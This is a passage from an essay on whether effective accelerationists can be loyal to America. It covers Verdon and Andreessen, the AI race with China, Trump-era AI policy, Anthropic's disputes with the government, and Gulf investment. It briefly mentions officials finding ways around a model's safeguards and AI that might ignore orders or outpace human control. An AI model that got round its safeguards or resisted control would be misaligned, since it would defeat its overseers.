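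#### If the fast country is an ally

The best test is a case in which an ally takes the lead, because it removes worries about autocracy and war. If America stopped developing AI and Japan continued, a liberal democracy would still lead, knowledge would still grow, and America could buy much of what Japan invented. Someone who is loyal to America only because it serves these ends would have little to regret. A patriot would be glad that the leader was Japan rather than an enemy, but would still mind that it wasn't America.

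Verdon told the interviewers that he left Canada because it was "going in the wrong direction", that uprooting his life was not easy, and that he is working towards American citizenship. We would expect someone with instrumental loyalty to choose a country for its direction. But that kind of loyalty can turn into devotion, as it has for millions of people who moved to America for better prospects.

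Citizenship would also add a promise, since new Americans swear an oath that normally includes bearing arms for the country when the law requires it. Nothing in the oath releases them if another country builds AI faster. John Schaar, a political theorist discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought American patriotism in general works this way, because Americans don't share a religion or an ancestry and are instead bound together by promising each other to uphold certain principles. An accelerationist who keeps promises could be loyal to America in this way however fast it grows.

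### Can an accelerationist be loyal for any other reason?

A critic who thinks that e/acc permits only instrumental loyalty could argue as follows:

1. The goal is the growth of civilisation as a whole, judged impartially.
2. A state matters for what it contributes to that growth.
3. How much each state contributes changes with its laws, its leaders and its luck.
4. An accelerationist should therefore support a state only while this does more for growth than supporting another would.
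5. Non-derivative loyalty would continue after that point.
6. So an accelerationist cannot have non-derivative loyalty to any country.

Verdon accepts a view very close to the first premise. He told Manifold that he is trying to maximise how long civilisation holds together "and be impartial". He also asked people to step outside the game and look at all the competing tribes from above. This is close to what MacIntyre calls the impersonal standpoint and considers incompatible with patriotism.

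In the same interview, though, he advised people to use technology for the good of their family, their company or their clan, or "whatever you're trying to have persisted". That advice treats acceleration as a means of preserving whatever a person already loves, which could easily be a country. Americans who took it would try to make America faster so that it doesn't fade out, rather than go over to a faster rival. A patriot can therefore adopt the slogan "Accelerate or die" but not "follow the will of the universe", and Verdon moves between the two without saying which comes first.

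The second premise is a fair reading of the *Notes*, and the third is hard to dispute. The problem is between steps 4 and 6, where the critic assumes that accelerationists have no other values or always put growth first. Without that assumption, the argument proves only that e/acc doesn't supply a reason for non-derivative loyalty. Accelerationists could still have such a reason from elsewhere, just as many vegetarians love their countries for reasons unrelated to vegetarianism.

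How much room e/acc leaves for loyalty to a country depends on whose version one accepts. Verdon presents it as a whole framework, built from physics, for judging what is good and moral, and he calls more intelligence for civilisation "the ultimate good". Anyone who accepts all of that has little room for a loyalty that could slow growth. Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and says that abundance leaves people free to make their own choices about religion and politics, so his readers can be as patriotic as they like. Most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles have probably never considered the question.

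Utilitarians have the same difficulty with patriotism, since they count everyone's happiness equally. In 1988 the philosopher Robert Goodin tried to solve it by treating special duties to compatriots as a division of labour, in which each state looks after its own people because that is an efficient way to look after everyone. He admitted that on this view our fellow countrymen are "not so very special after all". Effective altruists who reason like utilitarians share this problem, so they are badly placed to criticise e/acc for it.

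Still, e/acc treats the people of a country that falls behind much worse than utilitarianism does. A utilitarian who stopped supporting a slow country would still count the welfare of everyone in it. Verdon counts captured energy and intelligence, to which those people contribute little, and he told Hsu that people who don't accept civilisation's climb will be left behind. Patriots normally care about their compatriots regardless of how useful those people are to progress. A nationalist therefore has more reason to worry about what Verdon measures than about the conditions on his loyalty.

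### Free states and constitutional patriotism

Accelerationists could reply that their dislike of central control ties them to liberal states, and to America in particular. Patriotism based on principles has a respectable precedent. Noema's *‘Constitutional Patriotism’* explains that after the Nazi period, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted Germans to shift their allegiance from the ethnic nation to democratic institutions and norms. Müller (2009), in *Seven Ways to Misunderstand Constitutional Patriotism*, defines the idea as political attachment centred on the norms and values of a liberal democratic constitution. Verdon seems to feel some of this attachment. He invokes the First and Second Amendments to defend people's access to AI, and he warned on Manifold that central control of AI would destroy democracy.

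The *Notes* give him less support, because they argue against central control on the grounds that it doesn't work. That argument would be much weaker if AI ever made planners competent. A constitutional patriot would still object, because she values a form of rule that "free and equal citizens can justify to each other", as Müller's *A general theory of constitutional patriotism* puts it. A planner can be efficient without asking citizens for their agreement.

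The reply also doesn't single out America. If an accelerationist values free markets and free speech, any country that has them is a suitable object of loyalty, and the one with the most is the best. Critics of Habermas similarly object that German democrats could as well be loyal to the Dutch constitution as to their own. Defenders answer that people become attached to a particular constitutional culture with its own history, and The Constitutionalist's *What’s the Question to which Patriotism is supposed to be the Answer?* (2021) adds that it is legitimate to give priority to the fellow citizens who help to keep a democracy going. An accelerationist can say this too, but only by borrowing it from constitutional patriotism, since in the founders' archipelago states compete for members and nobody gives a fellow member priority.

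### Is conditional loyalty unusual?

Most political and religious creeds place something above the state. Catholics put God first, socialists the working class and libertarians individual rights. The political theorist William Galston writes in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of a Reasonable Patriotism* (2008) that he can reject "My country, right or wrong", believe that his conscience sometimes outranks his country, and still be a patriot. It would be unfair to demand unconditional loyalty from accelerationists when hardly anybody demands it from Galston.

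But Galston and Nathanson withdraw their support when their own country does something wrong, whereas someone who cares only about growth withdraws it when another country does better. A government could keep every promise and still lose that person because its economy was growing at 2 per cent and a rival's at 3. So critics who point out that an accelerationist's loyalty has conditions also need evidence that it depends on America's lead.

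While America builds the best AI systems in the world, patriots and people who only want speed can support many of the same policies, so it is hard to tell their motives apart. Their motives become visible when the country's interest requires slowing progress or giving up money, for example by keeping a discovery secret or refusing a profitable sale.

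## How do accelerationists argue that faster AI serves America, and how have they acted?

Accelerationists who say that faster AI is good for America usually argue from its rivalry with China:

1. The country that leads in AI will also lead in wealth and military power.
2. China wants that lead and won't slow down, whatever America does.
3. American regulation slows only the companies that obey it, which are mostly American.
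4. So America should build AI as fast as it can.

Andreessen put the case most fully in his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins "global AI dominance", because its government sees AI as a means of "authoritarian population control" and intends to spread it abroad. He answered with Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War, "we win, they lose", and wanted companies, scientists and governments to work together until American and Western AI dominated the world, eventually including China.

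Verdon agrees that China wouldn't stop, but he can't easily accept Andreessen's goal of American supremacy, because he fears any large gap in AI power, including an American lead. The case for supremacy therefore comes from Andreessen, an investor, rather than from Verdon, e/acc's founder. Other sympathisers fall somewhere in between. The show notes for *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, a podcast by the investor and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, present e/acc as the start of a renaissance "in the West".

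### American Dynamism

Andreessen's firm, a16z, also invests in companies that it says "support the national interest". Katherine Boyle, a partner at the firm, launched the investment programme, American Dynamism, in January 2022. It has backed Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, Saronic, which makes crewless boats, and Hadrian, which runs automated factories for aerospace parts. In January 2026 a16z set aside about $1.2 billion for the programme out of roughly $15 billion in new funds.

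American Dynamism is four months older than e/acc and rests on a different theory. Verdon trusts markets because companies that fail their customers go out of business. But Anduril's main customer is the Pentagon, which spends taxpayers' money and can keep a bad supplier in business for decades. An investor who wants the Pentagon to buy more from startups is asking for better industrial policy, which is very different from leaving things to the market.

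This is probably the part of a16z's record that serves the national interest most plainly, though patriotism and profit recommend the same investments here.

### Would a lead in AI make a country powerful?

A lead of a few months at the frontier may matter less than accelerationists assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy matters more to a country's rise than inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but America pulled ahead economically, partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who put machine tools to use in one industry after another. If AI follows that pattern, America should worry most about whether its factories and hospitals use AI well. That supports the accelerationists' wish for cheap,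 widely available AI, but gives much less support to the idea that the best laboratories must avoid even short delays.

A military lead can also achieve less than a country expects. America was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it still couldn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

A small lead in AI could keep growing, because a company with better AI can use it to do research faster. A lead of a few months might then matter a great deal. But AI that improves itself faster than people can follow is also what safety researchers fear most. Accelerationists can consistently believe that AI will be decisive and that it will stay obedient, since a tool can be powerful without having plans of its own. But they need good evidence that it will stay obedient, and the more powerful they expect it to be, the stronger that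 evidence must be.

### Is China in the same race?

In a 2017 national plan, China's government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its more recent targets are largely about using AI. Under the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, officials want more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. That looks more like the process Ding describes than a race to AGI. Some Chinese companies are racing, including DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said AGI is its goal. The government could decide to join them. Andreessen is right that China is a serious competitor, but it wants AI for more than population control.

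Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how it would respond to an American slowdown. Verdon expects cheating because AI has "too much upside", but China's response also depends on how dangerous each side thinks a race would be. Suppose each country scores the possible outcomes as below. The top row leaves out any danger. The bottom row includes a 10 per cent chance, if either country races, of a disaster that takes 100 points from each.

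| | Both hold back | We race, they hold back | Both race | We hold back, they race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of disaster | 5 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 per cent risk if anyone races | 5 | 0 | −7 | −10 |

In the top row, racing is better whatever the other side does (10 beats 5, and 3 beats 0). In this situation, which is the one Verdon describes, a promise to stop is worthless. In the bottom row, racing is still better if the other side races, but a country that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (5 beats 0). With these scores, holding back together becomes the better choice once the risk passes 5 per cent. Both countries then have a reason to keep a deal, provided each can check on the other.

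Although the scores are invented and real governments don't agree on them, they show that whether China slows down depends partly on what its leaders believe about the risk. American officials who call the danger imaginary give those leaders no reason to take it more seriously.

### Whom does regulation slow?

Chinese AI companies have to obey rules too. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass security assessments and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". American rules would also apply to a Chinese company that sold its services in America. So the useful comparison is how heavily each country's rules burden AI companies.

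Those burdens vary a lot. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Lawyers can do most of that work while engineers keep training models. A cap on the size of training runs, by contrast, would slow a company directly. The race argument is fairly strong against a cap that only America imposes, but it gives little reason to oppose SB 53.

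The industry's complaint about the number of rules is stronger. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI in 2025, and a startup with ten employees can't follow fifty sets of requirements. One national law would fix that without leaving AI unregulated.

### Does speed help if the results leak?

Building AI faster gives America a lead only if it can keep rivals from stealing its work. If spies copy every new American model a month after engineers finish it, China will never be more than a month behind, however fast America goes, and American companies will be funding both countries' progress. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who also wants America to win the race, warned in 2024 that the leading laboratories were treating security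 as an afterthought. Tighter security usually slows a laboratory's work a little, so the fastest policy may not give America the longest lead.

An unreliable model also adds little to a country's power. A general can't use a system that might ignore orders, even if it arrives six months before its Chinese equivalent.

The race argument still gives America good reasons to build power stations, train engineers and avoid pointless rules. But it doesn't justify going as fast as possible in everything, and it is also a reason to slow down wherever haste would hand American discoveries to a rival or produce systems America can't control.

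### The investors and Trump

Investors have done more than the movement's founders to turn these arguments into policy. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, a16z's other founder, announced that the firm would start donating to politicians and called its partners "one issue voters" who would support any candidate who favoured technology. In July 2024 he and Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump, and each later gave $2.5 million to a group supporting his campaign. In October Horowitz said that he and his wife would also give to groups backing Kamala Harris, because she was a friend.

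Andreessen and Horowitz said they endorsed Donald Trump mainly because of the effect Joe Biden's policies were having on startups. They objected to his treatment of cryptocurrency and AI, and to a proposed tax on gains that investors hadn't yet cashed in. They also believe that startups keep America ahead, so national interest was part of their reasoning. But the tax would have hurt venture capitalists far more than it would have helped China, and it's hard to say how much each reason counted.

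Once in office, Trump made David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks is a venture capitalist who had worked with Elon Musk at PayPal and raised money for Trump's campaign. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he had left the post by September 2026 but still advised Trump. Sacks is better described as an official who shares many of the movement's aims than as a member of it, because he doesn't appear to use the e/acc label and he argues from American competitiveness without mentioning thermodynamics.

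On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs. In July 2025 his administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Many of its more than 90 proposals could have come from an accelerationist, such as faster permits for data centres, fewer federal rules and support for open-weight models. But an accelerationist could not have written the plans to test how useful powerful models would be to people making weapons, enforce chip controls more strictly, and fund research on making AI easier to control.

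On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy AI models with "woke" bias. The order covers only government purchases, but a company that wants federal contracts now has to consider what officials think its AI should say. That is in tension with Verdon's wish for the First Amendment to protect synthetic speech.

404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that accelerationists badly hurt their own cause by backing Trump ("decel" is e/acc slang for someone who slows things down). The argument has some merit. Tariffs raise the price of imported equipment for data centres, and in September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Garry Tan, whom Verdon calls "a famous e/acc", publicly criticised Trump for slowing things down. He appealed to American success, objecting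 that America was telling people to build elsewhere in the middle of an AI race.

### Overriding the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge them in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law by himself, so the order's effect depends on the courts and Congress.

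Sacks and a16z both wanted Washington to override the states. That is a strange position for accelerationists, since the e/acc founders praise variance in policy and distrust central control. If nobody knows how to regulate AI, they should want fifty states to try different things. Their one good reply is that companies rarely build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can set the rule for everyone. But that supports a single national standard, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal law to replace them, would have left very few rules.

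The industry has also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 a group called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in pledges from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Lonsdale and others to support candidates who favour light regulation. It soon chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

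Few of the large donors to Leading the Future are strictly accelerationists. Andreessen has used the label, and Lonsdale's show notes call e/acc an "important movement that resonates with us". Brockman runs a company that light regulation would help, which is enough to explain his donations. Anthropic has its own interests too, so none of this spending is good evidence of how any donor feels about the country.

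### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Trump administration twice used its power against Anthropic. In the first dispute, early in the year, the Pentagon pressed the company to remove limits on how the armed forces could use Claude, its AI model. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) says the company didn't want its AI "making autonomous kill decisions without human oversight". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems.

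Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the label was "unlawful retaliation" and ordered the Pentagon to remove it, according to press reports in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). Lin also wrote that the military should have wide freedom to choose its suppliers. The Pentagon used that freedom to move 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). It expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

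In that dispute, the government wanted fewer limits on AI and the company wanted more. It shows what happens when a laboratory's principles conflict with a government's demands. Only the second dispute shows what accelerationists do when the government itself wants restraint.

### When the government took the fastest models away

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). The reported reason was that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic disputed that reasoning but obeyed. It switched both models off for all its customers (DiMolfetta,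 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

Trump's officials took two of the most capable American models off the market within a week of their release, while Chinese companies carried on. This went much further than anything Biden had done. Biden's order made companies report on their largest training runs, and Andreessen had given Biden's approach to AI as one of his reasons for backing Trump. Someone who cared only about speed should therefore have been furious with Trump's officials.

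In an interview with Manifold within days of the order, Verdon blamed Anthropic. He said the company had trained a model to be good at cyberattacks because it was obsessed with them, and that "they kind of did this to themselves". He described himself as "aligned with the current admin" and thought its AI policy good so far because it leaned "towards libertarian and deregulation". He also treated the two disputes as one. He said Anthropic had seen the military use its model against its wishes and had then lost the right to sell it to its other customers, and he took this as evidence that centralising AI power backfires.

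His general principles should have made him a critic of the order. In the same interview he called governments "the last people I want in charge of AI", and this order let a government decide who could use two of the best models. He is a Canadian still working towards citizenship, so the order may even have shut him out. But he never considered whether the government had a good security reason, or whether it should have this power at all.

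He did argue that the dispute would not have happened if the models from OpenAI and Musk's xAI had been as strong as Mythos. Competition would have made the order less damaging, since customers could have switched. But it wouldn't have protected customers for long, because the government could have restricted the other two companies' models too.

Verdon may have reacted this way because he trusted the American government on a question of security, which would fit with loyalty to the country he has chosen. He may have been loyal to an administration whose policies he mostly likes. Or he may simply have enjoyed watching Anthropic suffer, since he regards it as the home of the ideology he started e/acc to oppose. The interview doesn't show which explanation is right. His reaction is some evidence against the idea that he puts speed above everything, but it is only one person's reaction, given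 in the first few days.

### The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026

In September the pressure for restraint came from the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI. On the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he argued for slower development and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Musk's response was awkward for Verdon, who had told Manifold in June that Musk was preaching "straight up e/acc gospel".

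Sacks responded at once by asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thought product liability should keep companies careful, without officials having to approve their models. This is close to Verdon's position. Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the worry about AI was "becoming a panic". He suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

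Sacks's question has some force, because a company that believes its product could kill everyone shouldn't wait for a law before it takes more care. But his advice to the companies contradicts his argument against American restraint, which is that a rival that doesn't slow down would overtake America. By the same reasoning, Anthropic shouldn't slow down alone, because OpenAI would overtake it. The usual solution is a rule that binds all the competitors, which is what Amodei was asking for. Sacks could reply that he doesn't think a slowdown is needed and was only calling the companies' bluff.

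Amodei gave more detail in a second essay on 30 November. He called for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He also suggested that the government should be able to block a model's training or release, and that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He partly took up Sacks's challenge by announcing that Anthropic had put off training its next model for at least six weeks.

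How much the wait would help China depends on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, the wait is 75 days, and Chinese companies don't wait. If each new model makes researchers 20 per cent faster than the last, American companies lose about 12 days of progress per wait, and it would take about fourteen waits to use up their lead. If each new model doubles researchers' speed, they lose about 37 days per wait, and the lead is gone after five. The loss is therefore small while AI adds a little to research and becomes serious once AI does most of it, which is also when Amodei thinks the checks matter most.

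### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules that suit it. He had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. People who disagree with him about nearly everything else share the suspicion. Karpf, who thinks the AI race is dangerous, points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked for a slower pace. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Timothy Noah calls Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

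Parts of the plan would help a company like Anthropic, because audits and risk assessments weigh most heavily on small rivals. But the wait would most hurt whichever company has the newest model. Anthropic is also unlikely to have been seeking a friendly regulator, because Amodei proposed letting the federal government block its models in the same year that the government had blacklisted the company and taken its best products off the market.

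Amodei's possible financial motive also doesn't settle whether the plan is good. The investors who oppose it have financial motives too, and rejecting every proposal from someone with money at stake would eliminate most of the debate on both sides.

### Trump's changing position

On 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", Scribner reports. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters reported, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave America far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that America opposed any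 "robust regulation".

These statements are more consistent than they sound. Trump went from denying the danger to admitting that some of it needs managing, but he still makes the race argument that America must not fall behind. The shift hasn't hurt accelerationists so far, since Trump hasn't ordered a general slowdown. If he ever does, those who say they want speed for America's sake will have to explain, in terms of America's interests, why they know better than the government they helped to elect. They might have good reasons, since patriots can oppose their government.

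### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Opponents question the loyalty of effective altruists as well as accelerationists. In mid-September the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The slogan was part of a meme campaign that, according to Gold (2026) in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, cast effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called their ideology "pretty dystopian". According to Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Sacks says that groups linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex", whose rules would handicap America against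 other countries.

The slogan reflects a real philosophical difference, since many effective altruists give equal weight to people in every country, and some favour open borders. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left, which makes them a convenient target for a Republican administration.

The charge of disloyalty is weak against the people who actually want to slow AI down. Scribner notes that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist, although the movement has deep ties to the company's early staff and funders. Anthropic supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified work and has pressed for tighter controls on chip sales to China. It also turned down military demands that it could have profited from accepting, a refusal that could be wrong without being disloyal.

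Concern about AI is also much wider than the movement. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, though that doesn't mean they want a pause. But if the national interest includes a people's right to govern itself, officials can't dismiss as un-American a worry that most Americans share.

Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, has a standard of progress that is as impartial between countries as that of effective altruists. If this impartiality makes them un-American, officials who use that slogan would, to be consistent, have to apply it to Verdon too, even though they mostly share his movement's policies.

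## Does money from Gulf monarchies show divided loyalty?

Leopold Aschenbrenner questioned the patriotism of accelerationists two years before Trump's officials attacked effective altruists as un-American. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he called them "a sham" and wrote that they claim to defend American freedom but "can't resist the siren song of unsavory dictators' cash".

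Aschenbrenner argued for what he calls AGI realism, which he presents as a third way between accelerationists and "doomers" who want to pause AI indefinitely. AGI realists believe that AI much smarter than people will be the most powerful weapon ever built, that America must therefore lead in building it, and that its dangers are real but manageable. He wanted American laboratories to put the national interest first, and he wanted America to control the core infrastructure for AGI, rather than "some dictator in the Middle East". Earlier in the series he had warned that a host government could steal the models or seize the data centres.

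He offers no evidence for his charge about the money, and he doesn't name any accelerationist, government or payment in the passage.

He also calls accelerationists "stagnationists", because he thinks people who deny AI's risks are really denying AGI and expect little more than cool chatbots. That is a fair criticism of Andreessen's comparison between AI and a toaster, but it describes Verdon poorly, since he expects exponential progress and designs chips for it.

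### What did accelerationist investors take?

The best evidence for Aschenbrenner's charge was already public. In April 2023 Sanabil Investments, the venture arm of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, published a list of almost 40 funds it had invested in, and Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen Horowitz was one of them. Craft Ventures, the firm David Sacks co-founded, was also on the list.

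Sanabil didn't say how much it had invested with each firm. It was investing about $2 billion a year in total, according to Axios' *Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund reveals its VC portfolio* (2023). If it had divided one year's money equally among 40 firms, each would have received $50 million, about 0.14 per cent of the roughly $35 billion that a16z then managed. The true figure could be much larger or smaller, since Sanabil may have invested in a16z for several years and also buys shares in startups directly.

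As a limited partner, Sanabil supplies money to a fund and lets the firm choose the investments. Limited partners typically keep about 80 per cent of the profits, and the firm keeps the rest. Saudi Arabia therefore gains when a16z's companies do well, but it normally has no right to tell them what to do. Any influence it has comes mostly from the firm's hope that it will invest in the next fund.

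Ben Horowitz also praised the Saudi government. He called Saudi Arabia a "startup country", according to International Business Times' *Saudi Arabia Unveils Ties To Dozens Of US Venture Capital Firms*, and likened its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, to a company founder. American intelligence agencies had concluded that the prince approved the 2018 operation that killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, although he denies ordering it.

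A much larger partnership was under discussion when Aschenbrenner was writing. In March 2024 The New York Times reported that Saudi Arabia planned an AI fund of about $40 billion and had talked to a16z about it. The fund would have been about as large as everything a16z managed at the time. A firm that depended on one government for half its money would have far more reason to please that government than a firm that got a fraction of 1 per cent from it. But neither side appears to have announced such a fund.

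There seems to be no public evidence that Verdon, bayeslord or Garry Tan took money from a Gulf government. The charge therefore applies for certain only to the best-known accelerationist firm, though venture capital firms rarely reveal their investors.

### The chip and data-centre agreements

The Gulf states now want computing power as well as shares in funds. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, he and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and run it with American companies. The UAE promised to keep the technology from reaching anyone unauthorised, and the two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies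 and other approved providers.

In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres for Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The White House said the UAE would also build or finance data centres in America "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, Egypt Independent reported.

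The first approvals were small compared with the plan. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 35,000 chips use 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the planned campus's power.

In July 2026 the Trump administration went much further. Its new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without an American licence. Eight American companies, including OpenAI and Musk's xAI but not Anthropic, can do the same in the UAE. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can too, but their permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or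 get new approval. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that exporters still need a licence to send chips to a company headquartered in China, even inside the UAE.

This is close to the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted. American companies will control their own models on the campus. But Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls the company building the campus, and his government controls the land, the electricity and the police. Dubach (2026) points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the US government, which Aschenbrenner expected to take over the American laboratories, authorised the Gulf projects.

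So far the damage has come from Iran rather than the host countries. After America and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, as a possible target. By September, according to four people who spoke to Reuters, the project was likely to become a network of data centres spread across the country, and Emirati officials were considering putting some of them underground. Aschenbrenner had feared that the hosts would turn on America, but Iran's attacks also support his conclusion that America should keep its most important AI infrastructure at home.

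Work has continued despite the war. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders have finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity, and that the site is entering its commissioning phase. In Saudi Arabia, Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Stargate UAE is expected to cost $30 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion. Both countries are therefore still far from building what they have announced.

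### Is this peculiar to accelerationists?

Most of the firms on Sanabil's list, such as the large private equity firms KKR and General Atlantic, have nothing to do with e/acc. Within weeks the list had grown to about 50 firms, with Tiger Global and Peter Thiel's Founders Fund among those added, according to Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia wealth fund reveals investments in Founders Fund, Tiger Global*. Some American firms had refused Saudi money after Khashoggi's murder, but by October 2025 a prominent venture capitalist had told a reporter that "the Khashoggi era is over", according to the Sun Journal.

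The leading AI laboratories have taken Gulf money as well:

| Company | Gulf investor | Date |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Kingdom Holding, a Saudi prince's company, in a $6 billion round | May 2024 |
| xAI | Funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Oman, in a second $6 billion round | December 2024 |
| OpenAI | MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, in a $6.6 billion round | October 2024 |
| Anthropic | Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, in a $13 billion round | September 2025 |
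| Anthropic | MGX, in a $30 billion round | February 2026 |

The amounts are the size of each whole round, and the Gulf investors' shares of them are mostly unknown.

OpenAI has gone furthest in working with a Gulf government. On 2 November 2026 Altman was in Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements. Under one, the sovereign investor Mubadala will use OpenAI's models to analyse investments, and under another, a G42 subsidiary will spend five years bringing the models to Emirati businesses and schools (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

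#### Amodei's memo

Accelerationists are not the only ones tempted by Gulf money, and Anthropic is the strongest example. In early 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic, the company reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. That October, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

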